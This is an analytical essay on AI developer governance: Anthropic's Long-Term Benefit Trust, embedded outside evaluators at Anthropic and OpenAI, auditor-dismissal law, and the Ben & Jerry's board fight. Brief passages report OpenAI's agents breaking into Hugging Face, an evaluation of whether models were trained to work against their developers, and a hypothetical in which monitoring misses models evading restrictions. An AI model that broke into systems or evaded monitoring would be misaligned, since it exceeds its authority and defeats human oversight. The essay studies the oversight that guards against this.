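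The trustees were slow to replace them. For about fourteen months the Trust had only three members: Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined in June 2025. The Trust still had only four members in October 2025, a year and a half after Christiano left. In January 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

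An empty trustee's seat doesn't reduce the Trust's votes, because the remaining trustees still control the whole Class T share, but it does concentrate power. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen Anthropic's directors for more than a year, and any two trustees could have declined to renew the third. A vacancy also leaves fewer people to read documents, question managers and notice when something is missing.

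Vacancies on the board are more serious. One left the Trust without a majority in early October 2026. The seat had belonged to Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, who resigned in May. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The charter did not then require the founders' consent to a successor, so the trustees themselves appear to have caused the delay of more than four months.

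### Changing or ending the Trust

In 2023 there were three ways to change the Trust's powers, and the same rules applied to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, after which the trustees would in effect have been negotiating with their own appointees. A large enough supermajority of the stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

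Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said the required majority would increase as the Trust gained power. It didn't give the figures, which appeared in the charter under the name "Transfer Approval Threshold". An automated fact check in May 2026 by Longterm Wiki, a reference website, put the initial threshold at 75% of the voting power, not counting Class T and some non-voting stock. It was reportedly due to rise to 85% in November 2025.

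The same check found that 75% was only one of two alternatives before November 2025. The other relied on majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, the kind venture investors hold. If a bare majority of each was enough, the Trust was easier to change than the word "supermajority" suggests. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the charter, called Anthropic's description "odd and misleading" if it referred to this threshold, but allowed that Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement instead.

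The earlier charter also required at least 75% of the directors to approve any charter amendment that modified the Trust, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so any two could block an amendment. Once the Trust had elected two directors, they could have done so if both stayed loyal to it. But this rule covered only charter amendments, and a change made through the trust agreement might not have needed the board's approval.

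The only route that loops found in the September 2026 charter was a clause for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock. The conversion required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes.

The listing produced the rule NPR reported, under which abolition requires all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting stockholders. thezvi describes the coalition as the founders and the employees. Both descriptions omit important details, especially which shares count towards the majority.

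The Tech Portal's valuation of about $1.1 trillion at $83 a share implies about 13 billion Class A and Class N shares outstanding. Partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which don't normally carry votes. If that leaves roughly 10 billion Class A votes, a majority is just over 5 billion. The seven founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, so they would need about 3.3 billion more votes for a majority.

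The employees' estimated $232 billion of stock comes to about 2.8 billion shares at the listing price. If every employee voted with the founders, the coalition would have 4.5 billion votes and still be half a billion votes short. It would have to win over outside investors with about $40 billion of stock. In practice it would need more, because some employees would refuse and others hold options that don't yet carry votes.

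Class E could close this gap. Employees get extra votes on special matters, and ending the Trust seems likely to be one of them, since thezvi thinks the founders and employees could end it without anyone else. Shares already given away may also help. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

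The Class F share always has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If it counted here, the seven founders would hold a majority of the voting power by themselves, so they would need none of these allies and the second condition would be redundant. thezvi's mention of the employees suggests that the share doesn't count, as does Roberto Tallarita's warning that founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees. If it doesn't, the smallest coalition in the example is all seven founders plus the holders of 3.3 billion other votes.

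If the founders have to be unanimous to abolish the Trust, any one of them can block the abolition. A trustee in a dispute with the company would then need only one ally among the seven founders to save the Trust, but the founders left OpenAI together and have worked closely since. Finding an ally could be easy or nearly impossible, depending on the dispute. If only founders who are still members of the Founder LLC count, unanimity becomes easier to reach as people leave.

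Under the 85% rule, with the same 10 billion votes, overriding the trustees would have taken 8.5 billion, and any group holding more than 1.5 billion could have blocked it. The founders could have done so together, and so could a few large investors. The new rule requires fewer votes from investors, but they can't override the trustees unless every founder agrees. This shifts the power to end the Trust towards the founders, whose company it was set up to check. The change is relevant to the argument in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post about the original override, but it makes the founders, rather than the investors, the main threat to the Trust.

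The number of votes needed for a majority will also change after the listing. When a partner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which carry votes. If partners sold 2 billion of them, the majority in the example would rise from 5 billion to 6 billion, and the founders would need another billion votes.

### When the founders leave

The founders' special votes can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, another 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders would therefore lose these votes about a year and a half after at least five of the seven had left or become ineligible. Class E ends at the same time.

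The Trust can continue after that. It would still elect its directors, and the Class A stockholders would choose the rest of the board and decide general matters. thezvi concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That slightly overstates its role, since the Trust doesn't manage anything, but the trustees would no longer face a single bloc with 50.1% of the other votes.

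At the same point the board becomes staggered. The Standard reports that the directors will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so that only one group comes up for election each year. With seven seats, two groups will have two directors and one will have three. Large American companies have mostly given up this arrangement and now elect every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders. Companies once used staggered boards to stop hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about advanced AI falling into the wrong hands.

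Under Delaware's statute, stockholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Under that default, Class A stockholders who disliked a director's vote on a model release would have to wait for the director's term to end, which could take almost three years. If the three seats outside the Trust's control were spread evenly across the groups, stockholders could replace one director a year and would still lack a majority after replacing all three.

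Anthropic says that the Trust can generally "elect and remove" its own directors, and wording to that effect in the charter would override the default rule that directors can be removed only for cause. Without that wording, the trustees would lose their quickest way to remove a director just as the founders left. They would have to wait for terms to expire, or prove cause against a director whose only fault was poor judgment about risk.

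Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. If the staggered board were in place by then, outside investors would need two annual elections to win four of the seven seats and take control. They could then choose the people who decide what the public benefit requires.

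## Outside evaluators and auditors: who can dismiss them and what must be disclosed

A charter or trust agreement defines the posts of directors and trustees, but an outside evaluator has only a contract with the developer, which the public usually can't read. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both brought outside evaluators inside and agreed on what they could see and publish. Much less is public about how either company could dismiss them.

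### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every leading AI company to admit a team of outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Anthropic pledged "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models behaved as intended, including during training. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent. Permanent access would not necessarily protect any particular evaluator, since Anthropic could change evaluators every year and still always have one.

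The terms for METR followed on 15 October. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what Anthropic withheld.

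Ten days earlier, both Anthropic and OpenAI had still wanted strict editorial control because they feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Either way, the parties negotiated the present terms privately and could renegotiate them next year.

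Anthropic's other outside evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards, which gives SecureBio some reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic could presumably also move an evaluator down a tier without ending the relationship.

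Anthropic chooses its evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement: evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. It has usually taken no fees from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If Anthropic dropped METR, METR would lose its access but could still pay its staff. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is less clearly independent because its owner, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a business partnership with Anthropic to help corporate clients use Claude.

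According to the headline of Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company won't be able to silence the METR team, which is true of finished reports. The contract isn't public, and press accounts mention no notice period, list of grounds for termination or duty to explain one. If Anthropic can end the arrangement at will, as clients often can, it could do so before METR finishes its next report.

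Gyges argued in September that Anthropic can revoke at its discretion any authority METR has over it. Gyges also called METR understaffed and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The terms came out a month after the article, and the ban on vetoes addresses part of the complaint. The objection about revocation remains unanswered unless the private contract contains a limit that neither side has mentioned.

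Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. But federal law gives American bank examiners their access, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't tell them to leave. Amodei seems to accept that a promise isn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called Anthropic's commitment voluntary and unilateral, and proposed embedded evaluators as one of five elements of future legislation.

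### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman responded to the September pledge by calling evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and saying OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI systems. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives the assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. This is less than an employee's general access.

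Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most fully described. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Among other things, it will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

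These are careful rules for an evaluator that is still in place, but they matter less at the end of the four months, when OpenAI can end the relationship by not offering Apollo another term. An evaluator that hopes to return will be writing its final report while OpenAI decides whether to invite it back. A short pilot also makes sense for ordinary reasons, and a fixed term may be harder to end early than an open-ended one.

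METR has already described something like this pressure. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The Indian Express reported that they stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgment in drafting and redacting. Nobody had to threaten them for that risk to influence the report. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and other evaluators may not disclose similar influence.

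Labs and evaluators are discussing a measure that would make dismissal more damaging to evaluators. To prevent leaks, an evaluator embedded at one company might be barred from working at another at the same time, so losing that client would end all its embedded work. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban can't cover a whole organisation, though it might cover individual staff.

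A public letter with more than 200 signatures, including that of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, calls for evaluators to have independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Dropping an evaluator because of a report would be an obvious form of retaliation, but hard to prove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A company could create any of these conditions without dismissing the evaluator.

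### The White House Accord and the state bills

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) briefly lists the commitments. Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection were operating as intended. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes this and the other main clauses.

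The Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore picks its own auditor and presumably pays for it. None of the four commitments restricts a company from dismissing its auditor or requires it to give reasons. A company could replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one and still keep its promise to have an auditor.

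The Accord calls for an independent committee of each company's board to oversee the controls and receive the auditor's reports, but it doesn't expressly let the committee hire and dismiss the auditor. That power could be a useful protection, because managers would then need the committee's agreement to dismiss an auditor who had criticised them. Since the Accord is voluntary, a company could give its committee this power or ignore the committee.

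Illinois legislators wrote a requirement for outside audits of large AI developers into SB 315. A developer with a legal duty to be audited cannot drop its auditor and carry on without one, as it could under a voluntary pledge. But it could still hire a different firm every year. To prevent that, the law also has to limit who may dismiss the auditor, or on what grounds.

Two California bills focus on who may audit AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's designation on listed grounds, such as a change that compromised its independence from the industry. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency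 before carrying out audits that state law requires, and let people report an auditor's misconduct to that agency.

Both ideas protect the public against bad auditors, but neither stops a displeased client from replacing an honest one. Under SB 813's model, for example, a body that refused to certify a developer would have kept its designation, because only the attorney general could withdraw it. But the developer could have gone to a more lenient body unless the rules prevented switching.

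### How the law treats a dismissed accountant

Companies have long had reasons to dismiss auditors who won't approve their accounts, so the law on financial auditors is much older and more detailed than any law on AI evaluators. The United States, Britain and the European Union handle the dismissal of auditors differently.

In the United States, a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor. The committee needs no particular ground to dismiss the auditor, but the company must disclose the dismissal within four business days on Form 8-K, which is used to report important events between regular reports. Item 4.01 of the form covers a change of auditor, and Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission's general rules on disclosure, lists the required details.

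The company must disclose whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed, and when. It must also report any adverse opinion, disclaimer or qualification in the auditor's reports for the past two years, and whether the board or audit committee recommended or approved the change. It must describe disagreements with the auditor in the two most recent financial years, and the months since, over accounting principles, disclosure in the financial statements, or the scope or procedure of the audit. A disagreement must be disclosed if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had it not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. This includes disagreements that were settled, so a company can't avoid disclosure by giving way just before it changes auditors.

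The company must ask the former auditor for a letter to the Commission stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's disclosures and, if not, where it disagrees. The company must file that letter publicly, normally within ten business days of the original report. The company doesn't have to give the reason for the dismissal, and many companies don't.

British law gives an auditor more opportunity to respond before it leaves. A company's stockholders can remove an auditor by a simple majority vote at a general meeting, but whoever proposes this must give the company 28 days' notice. The auditor can then write representations of reasonable length, which the company must send to the stockholders. If the company doesn't send them, the auditor can have them read out at the meeting. A court can block the representations only if the auditor is using them to publicise defamatory material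 needlessly. An auditor that leaves a listed company must also give the company a statement of its reasons, traditionally called a statement of circumstances. The company must circulate the statement within 14 days or ask a court to excuse it from doing so.

Under Article 38 of the European Union's Audit Directive, a company may dismiss an auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a difference of opinion on accounting treatments or audit procedures. If an auditor is dismissed or resigns mid-term, both the company and the auditor must inform the national audit regulator and adequately explain the reasons. Britain kept a related rule after leaving the EU. If a company removes its auditor over such a difference of opinion, shareholders can go to court, and the law treats the removal as unfairly prejudicial to them.

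The EU rule is the strongest of these on paper, but a company that wants to dismiss its auditor can usually cite another reason, such as fees or slow work. The rule also covers only dismissal during the term, so an auditor can still lose the job when the term ends. An AI developer would have an even more plausible pretext in security, because evaluators handle its most valuable secrets. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer might still end an engagement over a similar incident, either out of real concern or as a pretext, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

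### Applying the American rule to an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has worked inside a listed AI developer for a year. In April 2027 it publishes a report concluding that the company's monitoring missed most of its models' attempts to get around restrictions during internal use. The company's head of safety objects that the test was unrealistic and asks for a different method, but the evaluator refuses. On Monday 3 May the company ends the contract and thanks the evaluator for its work.

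No current rule would require the company to report a change of evaluator the way it must report a change of accountant. If Item 304 applied, with "evaluation" in place of "audit", the company would have to file its account of the change by Friday 7 May.

| Subject | What the public would learn | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The departure | The company dismissed the evaluator on 3 May | Why it did so |
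| Earlier reports | The April report reached an adverse conclusion about monitoring | Evidence that the company had redacted |
| Approval | Whether the board or its committee recommended or approved the change | What managers told the directors |
| Disagreements | The dispute over the test's realism, and whether a board committee discussed it with the evaluator | Disputes too small to have appeared in a report |
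| Loss of trust | Any warning from the evaluator that it could no longer rely on managers' statements | Suspicions that the evaluator never raised |
| The replacement | Whether the company had already consulted the new evaluator about the disputed test | Approaches to other candidates whom it did not hire |

The evaluator's letter, probably the most valuable part, would follow by Friday 21 May. If the company claimed that there had been no disagreements, the evaluator could contradict it publicly, and anyone reading the replacement's first report would know to ask about the test. The prospect of such a letter might also make the company's own account more candid. A company that lied would risk action by the Commission, whereas nobody polices press releases about departing evaluators as strictly.

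The filing would show that two parties disagreed about a test, but readers without access to the models could not tell whether the evaluator had been right. The evaluator would also need an exemption from its confidentiality terms. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and under similar terms a developer might be able to block the explanation of the disagreement.

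The letter could also come too late, because its deadline would fall almost three weeks after the dismissal, long enough for the company to release the model. A listed company can't go without an auditor for long because it must publish audited accounts every year, but an AI developer that has only made a voluntary promise can leave the evaluator's position unfilled.

Companies could also avoid the rule fairly easily. Unless Item 304 treated the end of a four-month agreement like Apollo's as a departure, a company could let the contract run out and report nothing. The rule would also have to cover a cut from employee-like access to a lower tier, since the evaluator would still formally have the job. But developers invite most evaluators in voluntarily, and if every departure required a public filing about disagreements, some would invite fewer.

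Item 4.01 covers only accountants. For an evaluator such as METR, the closest item in the same form is Item 1.02, which covers the early termination of a material contract made outside the ordinary course of business. An evaluation agreement that costs the developer little might well not qualify, and the item doesn't apply when a contract expires on its end date.

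## The view that investors and founders must be able to remove overseers

Stockholders in an ordinary company can dismiss a director for any reason or none. People who want investors and founders to have the same power over an AI developer's overseers are therefore asking for the normal rule. A dispute at an ice-cream company has been the main test so far of their argument, which starts from the reasons for that rule.

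### The default of removal at will

Section 141(k) of Delaware's corporate statute lets the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to elect directors remove any director, or the whole board, "with or without cause". It makes exceptions for staggered boards, for directors elected by one class of stock, and for some companies where small stockholders can put all their votes behind a single candidate. Outside those exceptions, Delaware's Court of Chancery has enforced the rule strictly. In 2015 it struck down provisions at VAALCO Energy that allowed removal only for cause, and in 2017 it struck down a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem that required a two-thirds vote.

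In Britain, section 168 of the Companies Act 2006 lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority of the votes cast at a meeting, whatever the director's contract provides. The director may still be able to claim damages for breach of contract.

Founders have worked around this. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), a brother and two sisters each owned 100 shares in a family company whose rules tripled a director's votes whenever the others tried to remove him. The sisters' 200 votes lost to his 300, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the result. Anthropic's Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the general vote, is the same device on a much larger scale.

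The default depends on who bears the losses from bad decisions. Lenders, employees and suppliers have contracts that fix what the company owes them, and stockholders get whatever remains. No contract could cover every choice a board might make, and courts generally won't second-guess honest business judgments, so stockholders' main protection is the power to replace directors. Requiring them to prove cause would badly weaken that protection, because most bad directors' only fault is poor judgment. Stockholders also have a reason to be careful, since they lose money through the share price if they dismiss a good director.

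That last reason is weaker at an AI company, because if investors dismiss an overseer who was right about a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people who own no shares.

### Why the mission makes removal more important

Fried and Reiter nevertheless think investors need a removal power more when overseers pursue a public mission, because so little else restrains those overseers. Delaware law gives a public benefit corporation's directors no formula for balancing profit against the mission and the people the company affects. A director could give profit a weight of 20% and the other two 40% each, and the decision would stand if the director was informed, had no personal stake, and reached a result that some person of sound judgment could approve. OpenAI's directors would not owe damages even if they failed that test, unless they had a conflict of interest, and they must ignore profit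 altogether on safety and security.

An investor who thought OpenAI's directors were ruining the company would therefore have little chance in court. The attorneys general can intervene, but their job is to protect the mission.

Other companies have had controllers whom investors can't vote out, without this kind of trouble. A self-perpetuating charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey and uses the company's profits to support a school. A foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and spends its share of the profits on research and humanitarian work. Both need the company to make money. Fried and Reiter don't find these examples reassuring, because OpenAI's Foundation may have to stop OpenAI from making money.

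They also take little comfort in having sensible people in the posts today. The first protected directors at Ben & Jerry's had served quietly on its board before Unilever bought it, and in 2000 it would have been hard to predict what their successors would do. "You have to look beyond who are the people there now," Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

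Fried and Reiter also doubt that the public gets much in return. If one developer gives up a profitable but risky project, rivals without such overseers will take it up, and the engineers may leave to join them. Investors in the cautious company would then bear the cost of a delay that made nobody much safer. This is a serious objection to any overseer at a single company, but it applies equally to overseers who can be removed.

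Their preferred remedy is a supermajority override like the one Anthropic adopted in 2023, which they call a "kill switch". It works mainly as a threat. Before the trustees or their directors insist on something expensive, they have to estimate how many stockholders would rather end the Trust than accept it, and reduce the demand until that number is safely below the supermajority. Fried expects them to "back off" when investors are strongly opposed. On this view, overseers can still influence the company's direction, but only within the limits stockholders will tolerate.

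Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use the switch when the danger is real, because some would agree with the trustees and others would fear public criticism or government intervention. They therefore expect investors to use it only when most people would also think the trustees unreasonable. The argument is strongest as advice to investors, since Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's overseers were easier to remove.

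### Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2022

By 1999 Ben & Jerry's shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak. Unilever, a much larger consumer-goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's the next year and became its only stockholder. To close the deal, Unilever accepted an eleven-member board and chose two of the directors, including the chief executive. The other nine, the "Class I" directors, chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could ask for a Class I director to be removed.

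The board looked after the social mission and could block a trademark licence if it reasonably judged that the licence would damage the essential integrity of the brand. Unilever's chief executive ran everything else. By the directors' account, their objections in 2008 stopped Unilever from closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, though relations were often tense and they sometimes considered suing.

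Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, including in the territories Israel has controlled since 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so Zinger couldn't easily stop selling in the settlements while still selling in the rest of the country.

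On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The directors could decide that a licence should end, but they didn't control the company's website, and the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line promising that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and told NBC so.

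Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate. The deal let the mission evolve only in ways consistent with its history, which they describe as sustainability, philanthropy, support for nonprofits and cooperatives, and opposition to certain additives. The company's articles also described the mission as "nonpartisan", but the same sentence referred to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", which gave the directors a respectable argument too. A mission that supports both readings can do little to restrain the people who interpret it, and on this point the case helps Fried and Reiter even if they are wrong about the mandate.

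At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Zinger sued. The activist investor Nelson Peltz bought shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, and joined Unilever's board in July 2022. Jope announced his retirement that September.

By then Unilever had settled with Zinger by giving him the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, so he no longer needed a licence. The directors sued in July 2022. In August a federal judge refused to block the transfer while the case went on, finding that the directors hadn't shown irreparable harm. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction, but that didn't persuade the judge.

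The directors still had some bargaining power. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to pay $2.5 million in each of the next two years to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It also promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choices, and an arbitrator found in March 2024 that the company had acted reasonably. It rejected her next choices too. In November 2024 the directors sued again over the donations, the almonds and social media posts about Israel that they said Unilever had blocked.

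### How the protected directors lost their seats

Unilever had already announced that it would spin off its ice-cream brands. The Magnum Ice Cream Company took over Ben & Jerry's in December 2025, and Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum. The spin-off limited the damage that Ben & Jerry's directors could do to Unilever's other businesses, but left Magnum with the same board.

Magnum changed the bylaws to add a nine-year term limit, which applied retroactively and made Mittal and two other directors ineligible. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of business conduct, and the remaining Class I directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 six of the eight sitting directors had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who stayed had links to Magnum and Unilever. The Class I directors said Magnum had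 also blocked a new independent director they had tried to appoint. Magnum planned to name an independent chair, who would choose the other independent directors.

Magnum had no power to remove the directors, but it changed who was eligible to serve, and their protection against removal didn't cover that.

Magnum called the changes standard corporate governance, in line with the merger agreement, in a statement quoted in Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The former directors called them a purge, and in their May 2026 complaint they described a coordinated campaign to take control of the brand (summarised in BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)). Mittal sued separately for defamation. She alleges that Unilever threatened to tell the public that she was being ousted for financial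 misconduct unless she left voluntarily (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026)).

On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims in the main case and part of an eighth, and made Magnum the principal defendant in place of Unilever. The two claims left intact concern missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that Castel held that the Class I directors and the company's charitable foundation had no right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf. A dispute over the board's governance can continue, so the case may still produce a ruling on how the directors lost their seats.

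According to Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026), Ben Cohen, one of the two founders of Ben & Jerry's, accuses Magnum of gutting the independent board and has started a campaign to free the brand. After the ruling, he told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the issue was whether the company would keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with". Cohen had agreed to the sale in 2000, and neither he nor his co-founder kept a power to remove or protect the directors, as Anthropic's founders did.

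Fried told Gioino that the directors "could do whatever they wanted" and couldn't easily be removed. The second claim looks less certain now. Fried and Reiter anticipated this objection in May 2026, answering that the legality of the bylaw changes was still in dispute and that for over four years everyone, including Unilever, had acted as if the directors couldn't be removed. That is a fair answer about the damage done in the meantime, but the owner eventually got rid of the directors without an express power to do so, and the August ruling made it harder for them to fight back.

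If an owner will eventually find a way to remove overseers it can't stand, a published rule with a known threshold seems better for everyone than four years of lawsuits followed by a retroactive bylaw. Investors would know their rights, and overseers would know how far they could go. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in Washington University's law review, draws the opposite lesson from the case. It argues that the two-level structure exposed the mission to an unchecked parent with different motives, and that the parent should owe the subsidiary something like a fiduciary duty.

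The power to remove directors would probably have helped Unilever in 2021. But it would have weakened the directors in 2008, when Unilever wanted to close the Waterbury plant and backed down. Unilever would have had much less reason to listen to them if it could have replaced them that week.

### How far three companies can take the argument

The harm at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI is less clear than Fried and Reiter's summary suggests. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value around July 2021, and Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results the same week and warned that rising commodity prices would cut its margins. Jope's departure also followed a failed bid for the consumer-health business of the drug company GSK. The boycott surely cost Unilever something, but nobody has separated that cost from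 the effects of these other events.

It is also hard to say that OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of their mission in 2023. Altman kept his job, but six months after the crisis OpenAI set up the safety committee that can now stop a release. Fried and Reiter may be right that the company became less safe, but we can only guess how safe it would be if the directors had never fired Altman.

A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's calm so far is almost no evidence about whether its override works. The two companies without an override, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, operated for 21 and four years before their public breakdowns, which is one breakdown every twelve or thirteen years. At a constant rate, a company with no override would have about a three-in-four chance of getting through the three and a half years since Anthropic set up its Trust. Fried told Gioino that others might copy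 the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years, but a company with no override would still have about a 30% chance of getting through 15 years. The rate is based on only two breakdowns and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Gioino also cites as evidence that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not set up overseers of this kind at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Both had a reputation for caring about safety and had seen the 2023 crisis from inside. They may have concluded that such overseers do more harm than good, or they or their investors may have preferred to keep control.

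### When the overseer is right

An override puts the same pressure on a trustee who is right as on one who is being foolish. Fried and Reiter answer that investors will hold back if humanity is really at risk, but this assumes that investors can recognize the risk. When they decide, the evidence will often be uncertain and partly confidential, and most investors will hear about it from managers who want to release the model. They may therefore be unable to tell a trustee's justified demand from an unreasonable one.

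Even perfectly informed investors might remove an overseer who was right. Suppose a developer is worth $1.1 trillion and its trustees want a delay that would cost it $30 billion. Everyone agrees that an immediate release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of damage to other people, and that the delay would remove the risk.

| Who is counting | Expected loss the delay avoids | Cost of the delay | Result |
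|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders who own nothing else | $11 billion | $30 billion | $19 billion worse off |
| Everyone, stockholders included | $111 billion | $30 billion | $81 billion better off |

The stockholders in the first row could believe everything the trustees said and still vote to end the Trust. They could do so without being reckless or greedy, because under the ordinary rule of removal they are expected to protect their own money.

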